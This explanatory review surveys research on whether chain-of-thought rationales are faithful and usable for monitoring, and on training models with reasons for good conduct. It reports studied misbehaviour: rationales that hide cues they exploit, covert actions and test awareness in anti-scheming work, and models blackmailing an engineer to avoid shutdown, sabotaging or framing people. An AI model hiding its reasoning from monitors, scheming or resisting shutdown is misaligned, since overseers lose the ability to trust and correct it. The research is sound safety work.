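Training gives little reason to believe that a rationale describes how the model reached its answer, though people tend to read it that way. STaR's answer filter and the rewards in reinforcement learning check only the final answer, so a model that would give the right answer anyway gets the same reward for careful working, a vague plan or an argument that makes no sense. If the model was shown the answer before writing the rationale, the rationale can't be a record of how it found that answer.

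Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so researchers test narrower properties, which are easy to confuse. In the baker's problem, the rationale "6 trays of 12 rolls make 72 rolls, and 72 − 50 = 22" is correct because every step holds, and verifiable because a reader can get from it to 22 without seeing the problem. "Multiply the trays by the rolls and subtract the sales" is also correct, but it isn't verifiable because no reader could get a number from it. Neither property shows that a rationale is causally important, meaning that it affects the answer, because a model that can produce 22 immediately might write correct working without using it.

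Even a correct, verifiable and causally important rationale may leave out something that influenced the model's answer, such as a remark in the prompt that the answer is probably 22.

### Two kinds of test

In one kind of test, researchers cut the rationale short or plant a mistake in it, have the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. In the other kind, they add a cue to the question, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful rationale should mention the cue.

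Both tests have limits. When an answer stays the same after researchers plant a mistake in the rationale, the model may have ignored the rationale, or it may have corrected the mistake. The cue test covers only the influences that researchers thought to add.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues to questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The cues changed the models' answers, but the rationales didn't mention the cues.

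Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the rationales of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Writing a rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues had collected, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. In one algebra problem, the correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the rationale, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

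Replacing the rationale with dots gave no gain in accuracy, as in Wei and colleagues' test, and rewording it made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from the rationale's content rather than from extra computation or information hidden in its wording. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their rationales, perhaps because they could answer more questions without them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then gave the cue test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit a cue for reward, they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Young (2026) summarizes these results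 in *Lie to Me* and extends the test to other models.

Among the 12 open-weight models that Young tested, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of them. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

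### What happens when only the answer earns a reward

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed rationales through reinforcement learning with two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts a rationale of $T$ tokens after each token $k$ and makes the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and $p_T$ the probability after the full rationale,

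$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose that the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the rationale and 0.9 for the second half. The divergence is then about 0.37 in the first half and zero in the second, using natural logarithms, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the first word, CIR is zero.

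The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns verifiability. The researchers delete the answer from the rationale and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a rationale can pass with steps missing.

The study trained three Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus, geometry and matrix rotation. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the answer was practically fixed before the model wrote the rationale. By the end of training, Llama's rationale for one number puzzle consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

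The researchers also trained the same model to answer directly, to check whether such rationales contributed nothing. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model did about as well without a rationale as with one. On tasks where either measure ended high, training with a rationale gave accuracy 18 points higher on average than training to answer directly. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use the rationale when both scores are low.

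Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Training on the hardest MATH problems also raised both, with CIR going from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy went from 11% to 56%. So the decline seems to affect mainly tasks that a model can learn to do without written steps.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was fine-tuning the model on rationales from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks with very low scores and trained only on the rationales, not the final answers. With no examples, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, they ended at about 0.4 and 0.65, and with 512, SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy also rose from roughly 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

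The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward, for example

$$\text{reward}=\text{score for the answer}+\alpha\,\text{SR}.$$

Adding either measure raised both and left accuracy about the same. The gains in SR remained when the researchers deleted restatements of the question, so the model hadn't simply learned to copy it.

However, neither measure shows whether the reasoning is correct. In one of the paper's examples of improved reasoning on MATH, the problem is to find the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with the wrong corners, calculates half of 6 times 1.5, and also gets 4.5. A reader could follow this rationale to the right answer, and the model may well have used it, but the argument is wrong. Rewarding a model for depending on its text also doesn't make the text sensible. After training with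 the CIR reward, a model given a puzzle about swapping digits wrote two lists of unexplained numbers and answered 557.

### Training on traces from other problems

If a model can learn from rationales that have nothing to do with the question, their apparent meaning is a poor guide to how they help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a path and a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell, so a program could check every step the model wrote. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze had the correct path but a trace from a different maze.

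*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, did the same with artificial word problems and a model of 124 million parameters. The table combines the two studies and also includes Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pre-trained model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes.

| Model and test | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
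|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, familiar type of maze | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model, mazes with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar type of maze | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, cave-like mazes | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Small model, word problems of familiar length | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Small model, longer word problems | 18.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 |

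In the first two rows, training on swapped traces worked as well as training on correct ones, although every trace written by the models trained on swapped traces was invalid. In another pair of small models, trained on a different type of maze, the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces.

But the result doesn't extend far beyond small maze models. Valmeekam and colleagues consider the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with their main finding, because the model did much better after training on swapped traces than before. But training on swapped traces did worse than training on answers alone, which is the more relevant comparison, on four of the five types of maze they tested. It also did worse on word problems, and on the longer ones it scored about the same as always answering zero. The 10% from training on answers alone may mostly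 reflect how hard it is to train a small network on mazes from scratch, in which case any regular text before the path might help. The experiment shows that a trace *can* help without meaning anything, but it doesn't show that the traces of large pre-trained models work this way.

When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled only the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace, the model stayed as accurate as one trained on clean traces, even on longer problems. A model trained with 30% scrambled still scored 43.5% on the longer problems in the table, compared with 18.0% without traces. The remaining sentences evidently carried useful computation, which agrees with the results from traces with wrong digits.

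Their model trained only on clean traces is more concerning. It was trained on problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, but at 23 operations the share was 31.6%. Just over half of those invalid traces contained no error in form or arithmetic, and nearly all of these used the wrong quantity at some step, which a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed. Some of these errors are harmless, since two quantities can happen to have the same value. Still, the traces became unreliable on problems longer than those in training, even though the model had been given no incentive to hide anything.

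### When the model needs the written steps

Rationales can still be useful for oversight despite these results. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. Its experiments, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), suggest that it might. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning. A scratchpad can omit a great deal and still show what someone is working on.

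The design of current models supports this view. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation per token, as Nye and colleagues argued, so a calculation with too many consecutive steps must pass through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of simple operations between two readable points. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it is at most

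$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length adds only 20 operations. This is an upper bound, and it doesn't show how much harmful planning would fit into eleven thousand operations. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reaches a related theoretical result: on tasks that need many consecutive steps, replacing the rationale with filler text removes its benefit.

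Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a rationale affects the answer more when the task is harder. They planted errors in correct rationales by Gemma-2-9B and had the model continue from there. The errors led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, the easiest set for the model, 22.3% on MMLU's exam questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest. Differences in the kind of error used on each set don't explain the trend, because changed numbers, the kind used on GSM8K, led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task.

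Jia and Mu see two problems for monitoring. On easy tasks the rationale has little to do with the answer, and on hard tasks an error may spread before anyone can intervene. The problem on hard tasks is smaller if someone reads the rationale before acting on the answer. The problem on easy tasks matters most when the harmful choice is itself easy. A model can follow a user's hint without a long calculation, and so without writing anything down, which may be why the cue tests find so many omissions.

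### Rewarding each step

Checking the steps as well as the answer directly addresses the gap in the answer filter. Lightman and colleagues had people label the individual steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems, then trained a reward model, which scores solutions, on about 800,000 of these labels. It picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers alone.

The labels are expensive. At an assumed 10 cents each, 800,000 labels would cost $80,000, four times as much as the 10,000 written rationales in the earlier example. Once trained, a judge model can replace the human labelers, but the model it scores may learn to exploit it, a risk that led DeepSeek's researchers to avoid one for R1-Zero. Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, was also trained without step-by-step rewards, according to Puduppully and colleagues.

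Step labels also address correctness, not faithfulness, since a model can write a valid step that it doesn't use. Scoring the text may even make it reveal less about what influenced the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward model applied to the whole rationale favours fluent, confident justifications. It reports that models rewarded only for answers mentioned cues more often than models whose rationales were scored. It also reports that no current method reliably improves faithfulness on broader measures. The CIR reward and the method in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) try to improve faithfulness more directly. The latter trains a model so that information about the answer passes through the rationale instead of around it.

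### Reading rationales to oversee a model

Many researchers treat rationales as explanations of how a model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought do so, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

Overseers of a model can learn more from what a rationale contains than from what it omits. A stated plan to cheat deserves investigation, but a rationale that doesn't mention a user's hint is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Overseers should read the full reasoning when they can, since final answers leave out most acknowledgments of hints. They can also cut rationales short on a sample of typical tasks to see where the answers depend on them, and should repeat this test on harder or unfamiliar tasks. Where an answer can be checked independently, checking it is safer than trusting the rationale.

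The value of reading rationales also depends on how future models are designed. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one token to the next, so its opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Models that pass hidden states forward instead of words could do even more reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) encourages companies to track a related measure because many of the most worrying tasks, such as secretly setting up an unauthorized copy of a model, seem to need long chains of reasoning.

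## Training on the reasons for good conduct

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but not whether a refusal was right. To train a model's conduct, researchers therefore use explanations of why an action is right, rather than steps leading to a number, and replace the answer filter with a judge model. The judge is usually another language model that scores each response against written rules.

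Training for good conduct also has to generalize further than training on math problems. GSM8K's test problems are much like its training problems, whereas a model's conduct matters most in situations that nobody foresaw. Developers can't demonstrate the right action in all of them, so they hope that a model that has learned the reasons will act well in situations unlike its training examples.

### Learning the rules along with the refusals

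OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models to follow safety rules:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in front of each request, and have the model write a chain of thought and a response.
3. Have a judge model that also sees the rules score the results, and drop the poor ones.
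4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as rewards.

Steps 2 to 4 are context distillation that keeps the reasoning in the training text. Because the rationales refer to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn the content of the rules to predict the text. People write the rules but not the rationales or answers. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that uses written principles to produce training labels but doesn't train the model on the principles.

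In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message, recognizes the trick, and refers to the rule against helping people break the law, then it refuses.

In December 2024, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Those models differ from o1 in much more than their safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the rationales helped. The commentary *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* also pointed out that o1 scored only about 95% on one of the benchmarks, although refusing requests in a chat is the easy case.

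Other researchers soon built similar public training sets, including SafeChain and STAR-1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several and mentions one study in which simple reasoning made models about as safe as more elaborate reasoning did.

### Rules that a model can cite and still break

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method on open models. They had seven teacher models write safety rationales, then trained six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. As with mathematics, a more capable teacher didn't reliably produce a better student. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with only 1.5 billion parameters.

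The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe responses. When the researchers sampled eight responses to a request that a student had answered unsafely, often more than half were safe. The student's internal activations were also closer to the original model's on unsafe responses, which suggests that the old behaviour persisted despite the new reasoning. Choosing the response least like the original model's cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores by 8% on GSM8K and 11% on MMLU. The safety results call for some caution because the same judge model filtered the training data and scored the safety tests.

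In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried deliberative alignment on a harder problem, covert action. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines this as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They trained o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations to reason about rules against deception, then ran 26 different evaluations. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. In some of the remaining cases, the model reasoned about the rules and broke them anyway, and in a very few it made up new principles. Further training on tasks such as coding raised o4-mini's rate to 0.8%.

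Part of the drop may come from models noticing that they are being tested. After the training, o3 mentioned this in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. A separate experiment with o3 showed that such thoughts make covert actions less likely. Explicit mentions seem too rare to account for most of the improvement, but a model could recognize a test without writing it down.

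### Demonstrating good conduct and explaining it

Anthropic has published the most direct comparison between training on good actions and training on the reasons for them. In 2025, the company found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before the new training, the model misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame a person for a crime. Its pre-training data couldn't have included these scenarios, because they were published later.

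The researchers first trained on scenarios very similar to the tests. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge model found that the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct fell only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training was even less effective, probably because that model was no better than Claude at recognizing good conduct in these situations.

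They then changed how the assistant wrote its responses by adding an instruction to the prompt, which they deleted before training, much as OpenAI does with its safety rules. The best instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but with the instruction it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

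In a third dataset, unlike in the tests, the user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. For example, the security architect of a power grid wants automated defences to be able to disconnect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold. It explains that people who know the grid and can answer for the consequences need to make the decision, then suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

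To make this dataset, the researchers split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and behave, into small sections. Claude wrote a scenario for a section, then drafted and revised the user's message. It answered that message after being prompted with an instruction that encouraged responses in line with the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the whole exchange alongside the section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better.

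| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None of the sets below | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, good conduct with more ethical reasoning (about 29 million) | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up (85 million) | About 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | About 1% |
| Advice, without revising the user's message | 2% |
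| Advice, without rewriting the answer | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the near-test data with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and it improved conduct more outside the tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-test demonstrations reduced misconduct in the tests without improving conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

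In these experiments, "reasoning" refers only to the reasons the assistant gives the user in its response. The training sets contain no private chain of thought because extended thinking was turned off. In this respect, the data resembles e-SNLI's explanations more than DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces.

Training on the advice also changed the reasoning the model wrote in the tests. In a typical response to the blackmail scenario before training, the model called blackmail an ethical gray area and went ahead, because being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its goal. The trained model considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. This doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the choice, since a rationale can be unfaithful here for the same reasons as in mathematics.

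### What the rewriting changes

Without the final rewriting step, the advice data hardly helped, so its topic can't explain the result. But rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can change several things at once, including the advice, the tone, the level of detail and the reasons. The instruction used for the near-test scenarios has the same problem. It asked for honesty and deference as well as reflection, and might have changed what the assistant did in small ways that the judge didn't check.

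Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, which rules out the number of examples as the cause. A cleaner test would keep the action and writing quality the same and vary only the reasons, as Wadhwa and colleagues did when they shuffled the words of their rationales. The advice experiment is still good evidence that the model learns something more general than a demonstrated action, because the assistant in those transcripts never faces the temptation itself.

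Anthropic also designed the data, trained the models and ran the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test, and they warn that other developers may get different results with other models. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating.

### Documents about values

A model can also learn reasons from text that isn't a conversation. In alignment midtraining, a developer continues pre-training on documents about how an AI should behave, usually before any training as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that act in line with it. The stories describe how the AI characters decide what to do, so the model is trained on their reasons as well as their actions.

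The researchers tried training on documents and stories because they suspected that a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and fiction is full of AIs that turn on people. Sonnet 4 supported this suspicion by misbehaving more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that had otherwise received only general fine-tuning. The same text rewritten as questions and answers taught the constitution less well.

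The improvement also persisted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, but that training used only tasks that target harmlessness, which are unlikely to undo the improvement.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much weaker result from a related method. OpenAI trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses to behave well, and another on scenarios in which it chooses to behave badly. Each document also discusses why the AI avoided the alternative. Both models then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

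The model trained on documents about good behaviour did best on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. On more realistic agentic tests, average scores were about the same with either set of documents or neither. In chat tests, both sets often helped, and to a similar degree, perhaps because they made the topic more prominent to the model rather than because of the example or the reasons. The two results don't directly conflict, because OpenAI's documents didn't teach a particular set of values as Anthropic's did, and no safety training followed them.

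### Model Spec Midtraining

Model Spec Midtraining (MSM), which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, trains a model first on documents that explain the values behind a behaviour, then on examples of the behaviour. The examples might be consistent with several different values, and the documents influence what the model learns from them. According to McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, the main findings are that documents can shape how a model generalizes from later training and that teaching the reasons for a behaviour can improve generalization compared with teaching the behaviour alone. When they used this method with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuning on conversations instilled the intended traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations.

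Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to reproduce the original experiments on open models. In one experiment, some documents link a preference for cream cheese to affordability, and others link it to America. After fine-tuning on examples that only favour cream cheese, the model should support whichever broader value its documents gave as the reason.

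The documents may make a model more pro-American by themselves, though, without affecting what it learns from the cheese examples. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues compared how much the documents changed the value $T$ with and without the examples:

$$\big[T(\text{documents, examples})-T(\text{examples})\big]-\big[T(\text{documents})-T(\text{neither})\big]$$

If the documents raise support for a value by 5 points on their own and by 25 when the examples follow, the result is 20. A result of zero means that the examples added nothing to the documents' effect. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effect also varied between the two values within the same model. Llama had the largest result for America and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo had the reverse.

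A second experiment used Anthropic's tests of misconduct. The examples here included chains of thought that follow the written values. Baines and colleagues tested the released models again and got results close to the original ones:

| Training | Qwen3-32B, original (%) | Qwen3-32B, retested (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, original (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, retested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 54 | 51 | 68 | 67 |
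| Examples | 14 | 14 | 48 | 48 |
| Documents, then examples | 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

The documents improved Qwen2.5 a great deal but Qwen3 very little, because Qwen3 had already learned most of the intended behavior from the examples.

Baines and colleagues then replaced some examples with responses that violate the values. With 2% replaced, Qwen2.5's misconduct rose from 6% to 31% if it had been trained on the documents, and reached 65% if it hadn't. With 20% replaced, misconduct in the model trained on the documents returned to 67%, the level after ordinary instruction training, but was still lower than without the documents. Li and colleagues had reported that misconduct rose much less as bad examples were added, but their curve starts at about 50% with no bad examples, which leaves less room for an increase. Another figure in the same paper gives 5% for the same condition.

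### Reciting the charter and taking the cheap crew

In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives work first to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, or it can pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both policies lead to the same choice.

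When the two policies later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew, and the rate dropped to 13%. The two versions were almost the same in conversation. Both could describe the charter, and they said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

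The researchers got a similar result when they used reinforcement learning on a Gemma model that reasons before it answers. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell from preliminary analysis whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

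Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, and concluded that the models had absorbed it to some extent rather than just memorized it. However, models trained on larger document sets blackmailed less, so better recall and less blackmail may both simply result from more training. The researchers also report that Claude answers differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and that this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

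Training on documents helped models somewhat with rules that no example demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. GLM followed those two 53% of the time after training on documents about them, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses but included no worked cases. In another experiment, on an invented programming language, models became less likely to follow the undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning continued.

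These results are a stronger test of training on documents than of training on reasons. The documents state that a clerk's defining objective is to apply the charter exactly, which gives a model little reason to think the charter is fair or worth following despite its drawbacks. Anthropic's documents, by contrast, discuss principles that the model already knows much about from pre-training. The researchers also ran most settings only once, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

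### Side effects

Training a model on one value can strengthen or weaken others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Similarity in how two values were worded hardly predicted whether training on one would promote the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it acted on each value predicted this better (0.45).

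Broad improvement may not require separate documents about values. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model may recognize such documents as fabricated, since nothing else in its training data refers to them, and come to distrust the people who made them. A commenter on the essay replied that developers can tell the model the documents are synthetic. The commenter also cited experiments from 2025 in which the reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to what models learned from it, but acknowledged that this might change with future models.
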